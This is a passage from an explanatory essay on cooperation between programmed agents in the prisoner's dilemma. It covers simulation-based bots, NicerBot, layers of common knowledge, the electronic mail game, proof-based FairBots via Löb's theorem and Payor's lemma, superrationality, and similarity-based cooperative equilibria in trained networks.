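
### The limits of simulation

Other simulation programs can do better in some games. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 has 3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, who then receives 6. Player 2 can return 4 and keep 2, or keep everything. If player 1 runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if the program returns 4, player 2 gets 2.25 on average by keeping everything a quarter of the time, more than the 2 it gets by always returning 4. If player 1 runs the program twice, with different random numbers, and sends the money only if it returns 4 both times, keeping everything with any positive probability lowers player 2's average payoff. This works because player 2's program simulates no one, so running it twice starts no further simulations.

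Even so, Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation program can make full cooperation an equilibrium for the pirates without shared random numbers. The proof covers all programs that use their opponents' code only by running it, either on the other players' programs or on further programs with the same restriction.

The proof defines a program's step as the depth of its simulations. A program can detect only defections at earlier steps than its own. Let t be the latest step that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose that pirate 1 defects whenever it is at step t or later. If the others punish it by defecting, it still gets at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5. For hiring the lawyer to deter pirate 1, pirate 2 must detect the defection with probability at least 3/4, even if pirate 3 always detects it. Pirate 2 must therefore reach step t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But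 pirate 2 could then defect from step t + 1 onward, and by the same reasoning pirate 1 would have to reach step t + 2 with probability at least 3/4 to deter it. This is impossible because t is the latest step that pirate 1 reaches that often.

Programs that compare text avoid the problem because each can detect with certainty that another player submitted a different program. Tennenholtz's folk theorem uses such programs and shows that the pirates can cooperate without shared random numbers, but the programs are as fragile as the exact-copy program. The impossibility result also doesn't apply to programs that search for proofs, and groups of them can cooperate by Payor's lemma, a result in logic. Oesterheld told Filan that he expects the full folk theorem to hold for proof-based programs with shared random numbers too, but that no paper had yet proved it.

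## What agents must believe about each other's reasoning

In the cases so far, each agent learned how likely the other was to cooperate from an oracle, a simulation or past moves. Suppose instead that two agents can't observe or run each other, and have only some knowledge of each other's rules. Each then has to work out the other's probability of cooperating by reasoning about what the other knows. NicerBots can do this with much less than common knowledge, in which each agent knows the other's rule, each knows that they both know this, and so on without end.

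### Layers of knowledge

Even common knowledge doesn't determine how much two exact matchers cooperate. It implies only that p = q, and even that requires their predictions to be accurate. For example, the first agent might expect the second to cooperate with probability 0.3 and think that the second expects the same of it, while the second agent has the corresponding beliefs with a probability of 0.8. Both then follow the rule, and each knows that the other does, but the first cooperates with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.8.

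Two NicerBots can get further. Suppose both use the proportional form with ε = 0.05, and add one layer of knowledge at a time:

1. Both agents follow the rule. Whatever an agent predicts, it cooperates with probability at least 0.05.
2. Each agent knows this, so it predicts at least 0.05 and cooperates with probability at least 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.098.
3. Each agent knows that the other knows it, so it predicts at least 0.098 and cooperates with probability at least 0.143.

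Each layer removes a twentieth of the remaining shortfall. With k layers, counting the fact that both agents follow the rule as the first, each agent cooperates with probability at least

**1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.**

With ε = 0.05, the proportional form needs 59 layers to guarantee a probability of 0.95. The additive form guarantees kε after k layers, so it needs 19 layers to reach 0.95 and 20 to reach 1. With ε = 0.2, the proportional form needs 14 layers to reach 0.95 and the additive form needs 5. Common knowledge is the limit of adding layers, but the agents can get close to full cooperation without it.

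These are the same numbers as for successive revisions that start from full defection, because each layer applies the rule once more. But each agent now deduces how much the other will cooperate, and doesn't have to assume that any prediction is accurate. The agents need only a lower limit on each other's ε, not its exact value. If one agent is an exact matcher, the number of layers doubles, to 118 for the proportional form.

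The same reasoning guarantees very little cooperation in a group of three that follows the strict rule, where each agent copies cooperation only when both of the others cooperate. With ε = 0.05, even common knowledge guarantees only the lower fixed point, a probability of cooperating of about 0.053.

No one is likely to think through 59 layers one at a time. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) describes how agents could have every layer without doing so. If they reason correctly and share a theory of their situation, anything true in every case the theory allows is common knowledge among them. Each agent knows it because it is true in every case, so it is also true in every case that each agent knows it, and so on. For example, if everyone in a tournament took it for granted that the rules admitted only NicerBots, they would have every layer at once. However,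 Morris and Shin point out that facts learned from experience are rarely guaranteed to hold in every case.

Weinstein and Yildiz (2006), in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, prove a general result that explains why the higher layers of belief matter so little. Suppose that when a player's expectations about the others change, its response changes by at most b times that amount, where b is less than 1. Then the player's beliefs beyond the kth layer can change its action by at most bᵏ times a constant. In their example of two competing firms, b is one half, so the first ten layers determine a firm's output to within about a thousandth of the largest possible output.

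The proportional form has a b of 1 − ε, or 0.95 here, so the higher layers lose influence slowly. Exact matching has a b of 1, so the result doesn't apply, and a belief at the hundredth layer can matter as much as one at the first. The additive form also has a b of 1 below the cap, but it still reaches full cooperation because it adds ε at every layer.

### Doubts about the other agent

Real agents would rarely be certain that the other follows the rule. Suppose each NicerBot gives probability r to the other's being a NicerBot with the same doubts, and otherwise expects it to defect. If such NicerBots cooperate with probability p, each predicts rp. In the proportional form, p = ε + (1 − ε)rp, so

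**p = ε / (1 − (1 − ε)r).**

In the additive form, p = min(1, rp + ε). Below the cap, p = ε/(1 − r), which is less than 1 only if 1 − r is greater than ε. So the agents cooperate fully if their doubt, 1 − r, is at most ε. The table uses ε = 0.05.

| Probability that the other follows the rule | Proportional form | Additive form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 1 |
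| 0.95 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A 1 per cent doubt has such a large effect on the proportional form because it compounds. Each agent cooperates less because the other might be a defector, and then less again because the other is cooperating less for the same reason.

The doubt also makes NicerBot do worse against actual defectors, because it has to choose one probability of cooperating for both defectors and other NicerBots. That probability is too low against another NicerBot and far too high against a defector. With r = 0.99, two proportional NicerBots get 2.68 each instead of 3. Against DefectBot, NicerBot still cooperates with probability 0.84 and gets 0.16, when it would get 0.95 if it knew its opponent.

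If NicerBot can accurately predict its actual opponent, the share of defectors among all possible opponents no longer matters. It cooperates with certainty against another NicerBot and with probability 0.05 against DefectBot. The ε-grounded FairBot predicts its opponent by simulation, without needing any beliefs about the opponent's rule.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) seems to show that any finite number of layers can be useless, because its two players can't coordinate however many messages they exchange. Morris and Shin retell it with two generals, following an older puzzle in computer science.

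The generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy. The enemy is ready for an attack with probability 0.1, say, and only the first general knows whether it is. If it isn't ready, he sends the second general a message. The second general confirms that the message arrived, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message is lost with probability 0.01. If both generals attack an unready enemy, each gets 1. A general who attacks alone, or attacks a ready enemy, gets −10, and a general who stays in camp gets 0. A general should therefore attack only if he is at least 10/11, or about 91 per cent, sure of success.

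If the second general receives no message, he thinks the enemy is ready with probability 0.92, so he stays in camp. If the first general has sent a message but received no confirmation, either his message or the confirmation was lost, and the chance that it was his message is 50.25 per cent. He therefore thinks the second general will probably stay in camp, so he stays too. If the second general has received one message but no reply to his confirmation, he reasons in the same way about the first general, and so on. The generals never attack, however many messages arrive. Yet if it were common knowledge that the enemy wasn't ready, attacking together would be an equilibrium.

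NicerBots would do much better with the same messages. Suppose agent 1 is DefectBot with probability 0.1 and otherwise a proportional NicerBot with ε = 0.05, while agent 2 is known to be a NicerBot of the same type. If agent 1 is a NicerBot, it tells agent 2 so in a message, and the two exchange confirmations as the generals do. If only the first message arrives, agent 1 cooperates with probability 0.33 and agent 2 with probability 0.51. If ten messages arrive, both cooperate with probability above 0.95.

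In both examples, an agent always thinks its own last message is slightly more likely than not to have been lost. This doubt keeps a general from attacking, because he needs to be 91 per cent sure before he attacks, and if he stays in camp, the other general has a reason to stay too. A NicerBot cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects, on average, from the other agent, so each message that arrives raises the level of cooperation.

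Morris and Shin distinguish between agents who act in their own interest at every point and agents who reliably follow rules. If the generals obeyed orders given in advance, the best orders would be for the first general to attack whenever the enemy is unready, and for the second to attack if he has received at least one message. When the enemy was unready, this plan would fail only one time in a hundred. NicerBots are like the obedient generals because they don't reconsider their rule when they are about to act.

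### Common p-belief

The generals could also solve their problem by sending fewer messages. If the first general sends one message and expects no confirmation, he is 99 per cent sure it will arrive, so he is willing to attack. The second general attacks if he receives it. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* describes a variant of Rubinstein's game in which a mediator informs both players in the same way. The players can coordinate without many layers of knowledge as long as messages rarely fail.

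*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) proposed a measure that explains the difference. A fact is **common p-belief** if all the agents are at least p confident of it, all are at least p confident that they all are, and so on without end. Here p is a level of confidence, not a probability of cooperating. After the single message arrives, it is common 0.99-belief that the enemy is unready. When the generals exchange confirmations, the same fact is never even common 0.5-belief, no matter how many confirmations arrive.

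One can check all the layers at once by finding an event, such as the arrival of the single message, that everyone believes with probability at least p whenever it happens. If that event also makes everyone believe the fact with probability at least p, then the fact is common p-belief whenever the event happens. Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, shows that agents like the generals need exactly this condition. If each will act only when it is confident enough that the others will, they can act in equilibrium only when the facts that make action worthwhile are common p-belief at the required level.

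For NicerBots, common p-belief is sufficient but not necessary for cooperation. If it is common 0.99-belief that both agents follow the proportional rule with ε = 0.05, then by the formula for doubt they cooperate with probability at least 0.84. But in the example with messages, they reach a cooperation probability of 0.95 even though it is never common 0.5-belief that both are NicerBots.

Exact matchers need more than common p-belief to use a signal to choose their level of cooperation. Morris and Shin illustrate this with the generals in peacetime, who want to meet somewhere along a street, preferably at an open-air bar at one end when it is dry and at a restaurant at the other end when it is wet. One general sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is, say, 99 per cent accurate. Given their payoffs, each general does best by standing at the average position he expects of the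 other. On a dry day, the first general should therefore stand 1 per cent of the way from where the other stands when the forecast is dry to where he stands when it is wet. The second general adjusts similarly, and the only consistent outcome is for both to choose the same spot in all weather.

Choosing the expected position is exact matching, with positions in place of probabilities. So two exact matchers couldn't use such a forecast to cooperate fully on dry days and defect on wet ones. With any positive error rate, they would have to cooperate at the same level every day, and their rules wouldn't determine that level.

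### How two proof-based FairBots cooperate

Agents that search for proofs can cooperate without building up layers. When two proof-based FairBots meet, each needs a proof that the other cooperates, so each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first.

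The two programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem. For any statement A, □A means "A is provable". The theorem states that if arithmetic proves □A → A ("if A is provable, then A is true"), then it proves A. So unless arithmetic is inconsistent, it can't prove "if 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 = 2 is true".

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then A". Logicians can construct such sentences by a standard method of self-reference. Assuming that arithmetic proves □A → A, the argument has four steps:

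1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then A" is provable too, because it is equivalent to L.
2. If L is provable, arithmetic can also prove that it is provable. Together with step 1, this makes A provable, and so A is true by the starting assumption.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if L is provable, then A. This is equivalent to L, so arithmetic has now proved L.
4. Since L is provable, A follows from step 3.

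The argument relies on three properties of provability listed in the online review Inference. First, if a statement is provable, arithmetic proves that it is provable. Second, if "A implies B" and A are both provable, so is B. Third, arithmetic can prove the first property.

Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". By the programs' definitions, □B → A and □A → B. Arithmetic can therefore prove that if "A and B" is provable, then each part is provable, so A and B are both true. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable, so both programs find their proofs and cooperate. Critch proves a version for programs that search only for proofs up to some length, provided the limits are high enough.

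The programs don't need the same axioms. Barasz and colleagues show that they cooperate if their axioms share a core that is strong enough to support Löb's theorem and to prove that both programs can prove everything the core proves. They would cooperate even if one program assumed that arithmetic is consistent and the other assumed that it isn't.

### Why the argument fails for probabilities

Garrabrant's *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes how researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute could no longer get cooperation this way when they moved from agents that prove things to agents that predict probabilities. NicerBot was one attempt to replace the method.

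Demski (2025), in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, explains why Löb's theorem doesn't carry over from proofs to probabilities. For proofs, trusting one's belief in a statement is enough to establish the statement. But an agent can trust its probabilities without thinking that a particular statement is likely. For example, it might be sure that "if I were more than 90 per cent confident that we would both cooperate, we would", and still give mutual cooperation a probability of 10 per cent, because the conditional holds whenever the agent isn't that confident.

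The proof also fails because an agent can lose confidence with each step of an argument. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent confident in x and 90 per cent confident in "x implies y". Each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, so the agent can only be sure that y is at least 80 per cent likely. If it then uses y and another implication it is 90 per cent confident in, this minimum falls to 70 per cent. In general, if an agent holds two beliefs with confidence above c, its confidence in what follows from them is only guaranteed to be above 2c − 1.

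The same loss complicates common p-belief. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) describes a weaker condition, which requires only that each agent believes a fact, believes that the other believes it, and so on in alternation, without combining these beliefs into one. Morris constructs a case in which this condition almost always holds at a confidence level close to 1, but the fact is never common p-belief for any p above one half.

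### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a result that allows similar cooperation without Löb's theorem, and Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, applied it to groups. Let x be the statement that everyone cooperates. Each agent in the group cooperates if it can prove □x → x, which means "if it is provable that everyone cooperates, then everyone does". Payor's lemma states that if □(□x → x) → x is provable, then x is provable. The proof is short:

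1. x → (□x → x), because if everyone cooperates, they do so whether or not it is provable.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because a proof of x can be extended by step 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, from the agents' rules.
4. □x → x, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because step 4 has just proved the part in brackets.
6. x, from steps 3 and 5.

Critch counts about six lines in this proof and about 18 in one that first proves Löb's theorem. The new proof doesn't need a specially constructed sentence like L. Each agent checks a single statement about the whole group, so it doesn't have to reason about what a second agent thinks a third is thinking. A commenter on Demski's 2025 post compares the rule to an assurance contract, in which people agree to fund a project only if enough others do.

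*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a 2026 post, applies the idea to two players. Its version of FairBot cooperates if it can prove that "if it is provable that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The post proves that two such programs cooperate with diagrams of possible worlds, where each level of depth represents one player imagining the other. This proof goes two levels deep, while the one for the original FairBot goes four.

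Although the proof is simpler, this program cooperates with exactly the same opponents as the original FairBot. If it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, it cooperates, and its cooperation is then provable in arithmetic. Together, these two proofs show that the opponent cooperates, which is what the original FairBot tries to prove. Conversely, any proof that the opponent cooperates also proves the implication that the new program looks for.

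### A probabilistic version

Demski (2023), in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, replaces "provable" with "more probable than c", where c is a fixed level of confidence such as 0.9. Write B(x) for "x has a probability above c". The new lemma states that if B(B(x) → x) → x is provable, then x is provable. Its proof has the same six steps and needs only two assumptions about probabilities:

- Every provable statement has probability 1.
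- If it is provable that x implies y, then y is at least as probable as x.

Demski derives "weak distributivity" from the second assumption: if x provably implies y, then B(x) implies B(y). In the earlier example, the agent lost some confidence in y because it was only 90 per cent confident in the implication, but it loses none when the implication is provable. Step 2 of Payor's proof uses only the implication in step 1, which is a truth of logic, so the whole proof still works with probabilities.

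Demski wasn't sure that the assumptions were reasonable. They are consistent on their own, because giving every statement a probability of 1 satisfies them. But we would also want disprovable statements to have probability 0, and probabilities to add up in the usual way. Some statements are about the probabilities themselves, so paradoxes could arise from sentences such as "this sentence has a probability below one half". Demski conjectured that some form of the lemma would hold in many theories that handle such sentences, but called the result "only very limited evidence" for this.

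Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, tried to settle the matter with a theory by Paul Christiano that is known to be consistent. If a statement's probability lies strictly between two numbers, the theory assigns probability 1 to that fact. Kumar derives Demski's rules by assuming that a statement has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. He then extends the lemma to groups whose members require different levels of confidence. For example, if three agents require 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, they all cooperate once the group meets the highest threshold, 0.95.

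Demski objected that the assumption is false, because a sentence can have probability 1 without being provable. Consider the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 1". If its probability were 0.7, the system would be certain that the probability was below 1. It would then be certain of the sentence itself, which contradicts the 0.7. The same goes for any other value below 1, so the probability must be 1, which makes the sentence false and therefore not provable. In October 2024, Kumar added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused", though he stood by some of its core intuitions. His argument therefore doesn't answer Demski's question about consistency.

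If we read "provable" as "has probability 1" throughout, the steps of the argument hold except when a probability falls exactly on the threshold. But they show only that the agents are certain they will cooperate, and Demski's example shows that the system can be certain of something false.

### A check that DefectBot passes

Even if the theory is consistent, an agent that uses the probabilistic check can be exploited. Suppose it faces DefectBot, and let x again be the statement that both cooperate. x is provably false, so B(x) is also provably false under the extra assumption that disprovable statements have probability 0. The conditional B(x) → x is then provably true, because a conditional with a false first part is always true. The agent is therefore certain of the conditional and cooperates, so it gets 0 and DefectBot gets 4.

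More generally, an agent that always knows whether its own confidence is above c will pass the check against any opponent, so it cooperates with everyone, as CooperateBot does. If its confidence in x is not above c, it knows this, so it is certain of the conditional. If its confidence in x is above c, its confidence in the conditional is at least as high, because the conditional is true whenever x is.

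The proof-based version is safe because it has less self-knowledge, the same limitation that makes Löb's theorem seem so restrictive. Against DefectBot, it would have to prove that no proof of x exists. Consistent arithmetic can't prove this about any statement.

### Cooperating above a threshold

An agent could instead apply its threshold directly to its opponent, cooperating for certain if it predicts that the opponent will cooperate with probability above 0.9 and defecting otherwise. This protects it from DefectBot, but full cooperation and full defection are both stable fixed points for two such agents. No number of layers of knowledge can rule out defection, because the minimum probability of cooperation that the agents can be sure of starts at 0 and stays there.

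Agents with a threshold also respond to doubt differently from NicerBots. Suppose two threshold agents have settled on cooperation, but each comes to think the other might be a defector. With a threshold of 0.9 and a 5 per cent chance of a defector, they still always cooperate, whereas two proportional NicerBots with ε = 0.05 cooperate with probability 0.51. If the chance rises to 15 per cent, the threshold agents always defect, while the NicerBots still cooperate with probability 0.26.

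The threshold also lets an opponent gain by sometimes defecting. If the opponent cooperates with probability 0.91, the threshold agent cooperates for certain, so the opponent gets 3.09 and the agent gets 2.73. A proportional NicerBot would cooperate with probability of about 0.91, so the opponent would get only 2.83. Raising the threshold reduces the opponent's possible gain but makes the agent less tolerant of doubt.

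Unreliable agents raise a similar issue for Payor's lemma. A commenter on Kumar's post considers three agents who each have at least a 90 per cent chance of cooperating when their checks succeed, so the chance that all three cooperate is at least 70 per cent. The lemma can then show that the agents assign a probability above some threshold, itself below 70 per cent, to everyone cooperating. Demski replies that this is weaker than proving that they cooperate, since we can infer what they will do only if their probabilities are accurate.

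### The missing decision procedure

Demski (2025) asks whether Payor's lemma could lead to a general method for making decisions. Löb's theorem already suggests one for agents that use proofs. The agent looks for the best outcome x for which it can prove, for some action, that if it takes the action, then □x → x. It then takes that action. However, small differences in the agents' axioms can determine whether they cooperate, even if each is almost certain that the other's axioms are sound.

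Payor's lemma looks more promising for uncertain agents, but Critch's rule applies only to games in which someone has already defined cooperation. Demski sketched a search based on the lemma that would choose an outcome without that definition. When agents use proofs, this search is closely related to the one based on Löb's theorem, but the connection depends on that theorem, so it doesn't hold when they use probabilities. Demski had not found a procedure for the probabilistic case and wasn't sure that the sketch was the right way to extend Critch's rule.

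The lemma does not determine which x to use. If x were "everyone defects" and the agents defected whenever they could prove □x → x, the same six steps would prove that everyone defects. The designer has to decide in advance which outcome the agents should aim for, as with the direction of NicerBot's bias.

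## Cooperation between similar agents

Two agents that reason alike may be able to work out which outcome to aim for without a designer's help. If each expects the other to reach the same decision, each can look for the decision that would give the best result if both made it.

### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this way of thinking "superrationality" in the 1980s. Barasz and colleagues trace it back to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quote a version by J. V. Howard, which runs roughly as follows:

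1. Both players are rational and know everything relevant about the game, and each knows this about the other.
2. They are in the same situation, because the payoff table looks the same from either side.
3. They will therefore choose alike, just as two good students given the same sum will get the same answer.
4. That leaves two possible outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection.
5. Mutual cooperation pays each of them more, so each should cooperate.

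If the players can randomise, step 4 allows every shared probability r from 0 to 1, as exact matching does. Each player gets 1 + 2r, which is highest at r = 1. Superrational players reach r = 1 without an ε because they compare the payoffs from different values of r, which exact matchers never do. They also don't need anyone to tell them which move is the cooperative one. If someone swapped the labels "cooperate" and "defect" in the payoff table, two NicerBots would get 1 each, while superrational players would still get 3.

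With other payoffs, the best shared probability of cooperating can be below 1. *A Case for Cooperation*, an online essay, works out the general case. Suppose a lone defector got 8 instead of 4. Two players who each independently cooperated with probability r would average 1 + 6r − 4r², which is highest at r = 3/4, where each gets 3.25 on average. Exact copies that always made the same move would still do best by always cooperating, because neither could defect alone.

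The game theorist Ken Binmore objected that a player must also be able to deal with opponents who reason differently. He compared players who can't to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that he would have won if the opponents had played correctly. A superrational player who mistakenly assumes that DefectBot reasons the same way gets 0 against it. NicerBot with ε = 0.05 gets 0.95 against DefectBot, because it responds to its prediction of the actual opponent's behavior.

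### The causal objection

A more basic objection is that, even when the players really are alike, player 1 can't change player 2's probability of cooperating, q, by the time player 1 decides. Player 1's payoff is 3q + 1 − p, where p is player 1's own probability of cooperating, so defecting gains 1 whatever q is. If the superrational argument has persuaded player 2, then q is 1 and player 1 can get 4 by defecting. Reasoning alike also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since two players who both follow the dominance argument reason alike and both defect.

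Causal decision theory supports this objection because it judges an action by what the action would cause. Evidential decision theory judges an action by how good an outcome one would expect after learning that one had taken it. Against an exact copy, cooperating is evidence that the copy cooperates, which gives a payoff of 3, and defecting is evidence that the copy defects, which gives a payoff of 1.

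*A Case for Cooperation* defends the evidential view with an analogy. Someone seals two cards, either both marked C or both marked D, in separate envelopes. Alice and Bob each take one and travel a light year in opposite directions. When Alice opens hers and finds a C, she learns that Bob has a C too, although she has done nothing to his envelope. Similar genes, upbringing or information could link two people's choices in the same way.

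Causal decision theorists can accept all of this. Alice doesn't choose her card, whereas the dispute is about whether an agent should choose an action because it would be good news. An economist friend of the essay's author suggested calling choosing that way motivated reasoning. The author replies that the policy "wins at games", which is true if we compare pairs, since two similar players get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. But that comparison doesn't address the objection, which is about what one player would gain by switching alone.

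The essay also explains that two choices with a common cause can become independent once that cause is known. If Alice already knew exactly how their shared background inclined them both, she would learn nothing more about Bob from her final choice.

Howard's two students suggest a logical reply. When two copies of a program receive the same input, they carry out the same calculation. One copy's result doesn't cause the other's, but neither could come out differently unless both did. An agent should therefore decide as if it were choosing the result of the calculation everywhere it is run. Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, develops this idea. The theory needs an account of what would be true if a calculation had a different result, and no such account is generally accepted. The reply is also clearer for exact copies than for merely similar agents.

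### How much similarity is enough

Evidential decision theory gives a definite threshold. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability q₁ if you cooperate and q₀ if you defect. Cooperating then pays 3q₁ and defecting pays 3q₀ + 1, so cooperating is better if

**q₁ − q₀ > 1/3.**

*A Case for Cooperation* measures the dependence between two players by a correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 for independent players and 1 for players who always choose alike. In the envelope example, Bob gets a copy of Alice's card with probability ρ and otherwise gets a random card, so the difference q₁ − q₀ equals ρ. The table assumes that 60 per cent of the random cards are marked "cooperate".

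| Correlation ρ | Other's cooperation if you cooperate | Other's cooperation if you defect | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 2.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 2.04 | 2.44 |
| 1/3 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.40 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The threshold is one third because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and the other player's cooperation raises it by 3. In the essay's example, a prisoner who stays silent adds a year to his own sentence and takes two years off the other's, so the threshold is one half.

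The calculation is sound if one accepts evidential decision theory, but the essay gives little reason to think that real pairs of players pass the threshold. It argues that almost everything is correlated, and that players with the same payoffs and information will probably decide alike. But a weak correlation falls below the threshold, and the essay doesn't estimate ρ for any pair of players.

q₀ is also hard to measure. If both players know that ρ is above one third and follow the rule, both always cooperate, so no one can observe what one player does when the other defects. An estimate from people who have never heard the argument may not apply to people who act on it.

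### Policies that see one number

The causal objection no longer applies if we ask which policy a designer should submit instead of what an agent should do, because a designer's choice of policy can affect what the other policy does, as in a program game. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies designers whose policies can't read each other. Each policy receives only one noisy number indicating how different the two policies are. A mediator might supply this number, or agents might learn something similar by noticing that they come from the same code base.

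In the simplest example, each policy consists of a threshold. The policy receives a number and cooperates if that number is at or below its threshold, and defects otherwise. The number is the distance between the two policies' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, each policy receives 0.25 plus noise, so the first cooperates with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.5.

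If both thresholds are 1, neither policy receives a number above its threshold, so both always cooperate. The table shows what happens if designer 2 keeps a threshold of 1 and designer 1 changes theirs.

| Threshold 1 | Policy 1 cooperates | Policy 2 cooperates | Payoff 1 | Payoff 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **3.00** | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.90 | 2.50 |
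| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When designer 1 lowers the threshold by 0.1, policy 1 becomes stricter and also observes a larger difference, so its probability of cooperating falls by 0.2. This raises designer 1's payoff by 0.2. But policy 2 also observes the larger difference, and its probability of cooperating falls by 0.1, which lowers designer 1's payoff by 0.3. It is therefore an equilibrium for both designers to set a threshold of 1. The same reasoning works in any version of the game where the other player's cooperation raises a player's payoff by at least twice as much as the player's own cooperation lowers it.

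Raising the threshold is also a mistake, because it makes the policies less alike without making policy 1 cooperate more. A designer who borrowed NicerBot's idea and set a threshold 0.05 above the other's would lose 0.15.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any two equal thresholds above 0 and up to 1 form an equilibrium. Any two thresholds at or below 0 also form one, in which both policies always defect. If both thresholds are 0.3, each policy cooperates with probability 0.3 and gets 1.6. Every level at which two exact matchers might settle is therefore an equilibrium, and the signal doesn't determine which one they reach. A designer's best reply to any threshold above 0 and up to 1 is to choose the same threshold, so two designers who take turns improving their policies are themselves exact matchers. Superrational designers would both choose 1, but that requires the designers to be similar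 as well as their policies.

More noise doesn't prevent cooperation in this example. If the noise ranges from 0 to 10, the designers can multiply their thresholds by ten. But if the noise has no upper limit, full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, because even copies will sometimes look very different. If the noise follows a normal distribution and an agent gains only twice as much from the other's cooperation as it loses by cooperating itself, policies in equilibrium cooperate at most half the time. With the payoffs used here, that maximum rises to about 96 per cent.

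### Which outcomes a similarity measure can support

Oesterheld and colleagues' folk theorem shows that any outcome that gives each player more than its minimax payoff is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. The measure they construct is 0 if the designers submit the two intended policies and 1 if either submits anything else, and the intended policies punish the other player when the measure is 1. With the payoffs used here, one such equilibrium has player 1 always cooperating and getting 2, while player 2 cooperates two thirds of the time and gets 3.33. This measure fits the idea of similarity only loosely, because it can be 0 for two different policies and 1 for two copies.

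A second theorem excludes such lopsided results under stricter conditions. The game must be symmetric and have additively separable payoffs, as this one does. The similarity measure must treat the players alike, and a policy must be at least as similar to its own copy as to any other policy. Each designer must also be able to produce any behaviour with a policy that looks as different as possible from the other's. Then the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both. Otherwise, the player who got less could submit a copy of the other's policy and do better. Mutual defection can still be an equilibrium, so the designers have to find a better one.

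### Training networks to cooperate with copies

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could find a cooperative equilibrium by learning. In their version of the dilemma, each player's move is a mathematical function. One function represents full cooperation and another full defection, and the payoffs depend on how close the players' functions are to these two. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1, and mutual defection gives each −5. A player gains five times as much from the other's cooperation as they lose by cooperating. The ratio is three in the table used here, so cooperation is easier to sustain in their version.

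Each network received a noisy measure of how much the two networks' outputs differed. The networks took turns adjusting themselves to increase their own payoffs. When they started from random settings, all 26 pairs ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating only with similar opponents raises a network's payoff only if its opponent already does something similar, so neither network could gain by starting.

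The researchers then trained each network separately before pairing them, rewarding it for doing well both against a copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents. The networks learned to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect more as it grew. After this pretraining, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 pairs was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The payoffs of the two networks in a pair differed by only 0.04 on average, in line with the theorem about equal payoffs.

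This is good evidence that some cooperation can survive selfish learning, but pretraining had to produce it first. The networks cooperated almost fully when they first met, then quickly learned to cooperate less. Pretraining against random opponents also prepares a network poorly for a trained opponent that looks similar but defects. The researchers also tried LOLA, a method in which each network accounts for how the other learns. It sometimes led to cooperation between similar networks, but less reliably than pretraining.

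### Agents that predict their own actions

In these experiments, someone had to measure how similar the networks were and give them the result. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) describes idealised agents that infer this similarity themselves.

In the 2025 theory, each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole "universe", including the agent's own behavior, whereas most theories of learning separate the agent from the world it learns about. The agent therefore treats its own actions, like its observations, as evidence about which universe it is in. Before acting, it predicts what would follow each possible action and chooses the action with the best prediction, as in evidential decision theory. If many of the likely universes contain two agents with the same program or training, the agent's own cooperation is evidence that the other agent will cooperate.

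One example involves two identical agents that don't know they are identical. They play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round, so neither has anything to gain from a good reputation. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and assumes that otherwise the other's policy is drawn independently from a known pool of deterministic policies.

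Let w be the probability an agent currently assigns to facing a copy of itself. If it cooperates, the probability it assigns to the other agent cooperating is exactly w higher than if it defects. So w has the same role as ρ in the earlier calculation, and with the payoffs used here, the agent cooperates when w is above one third.

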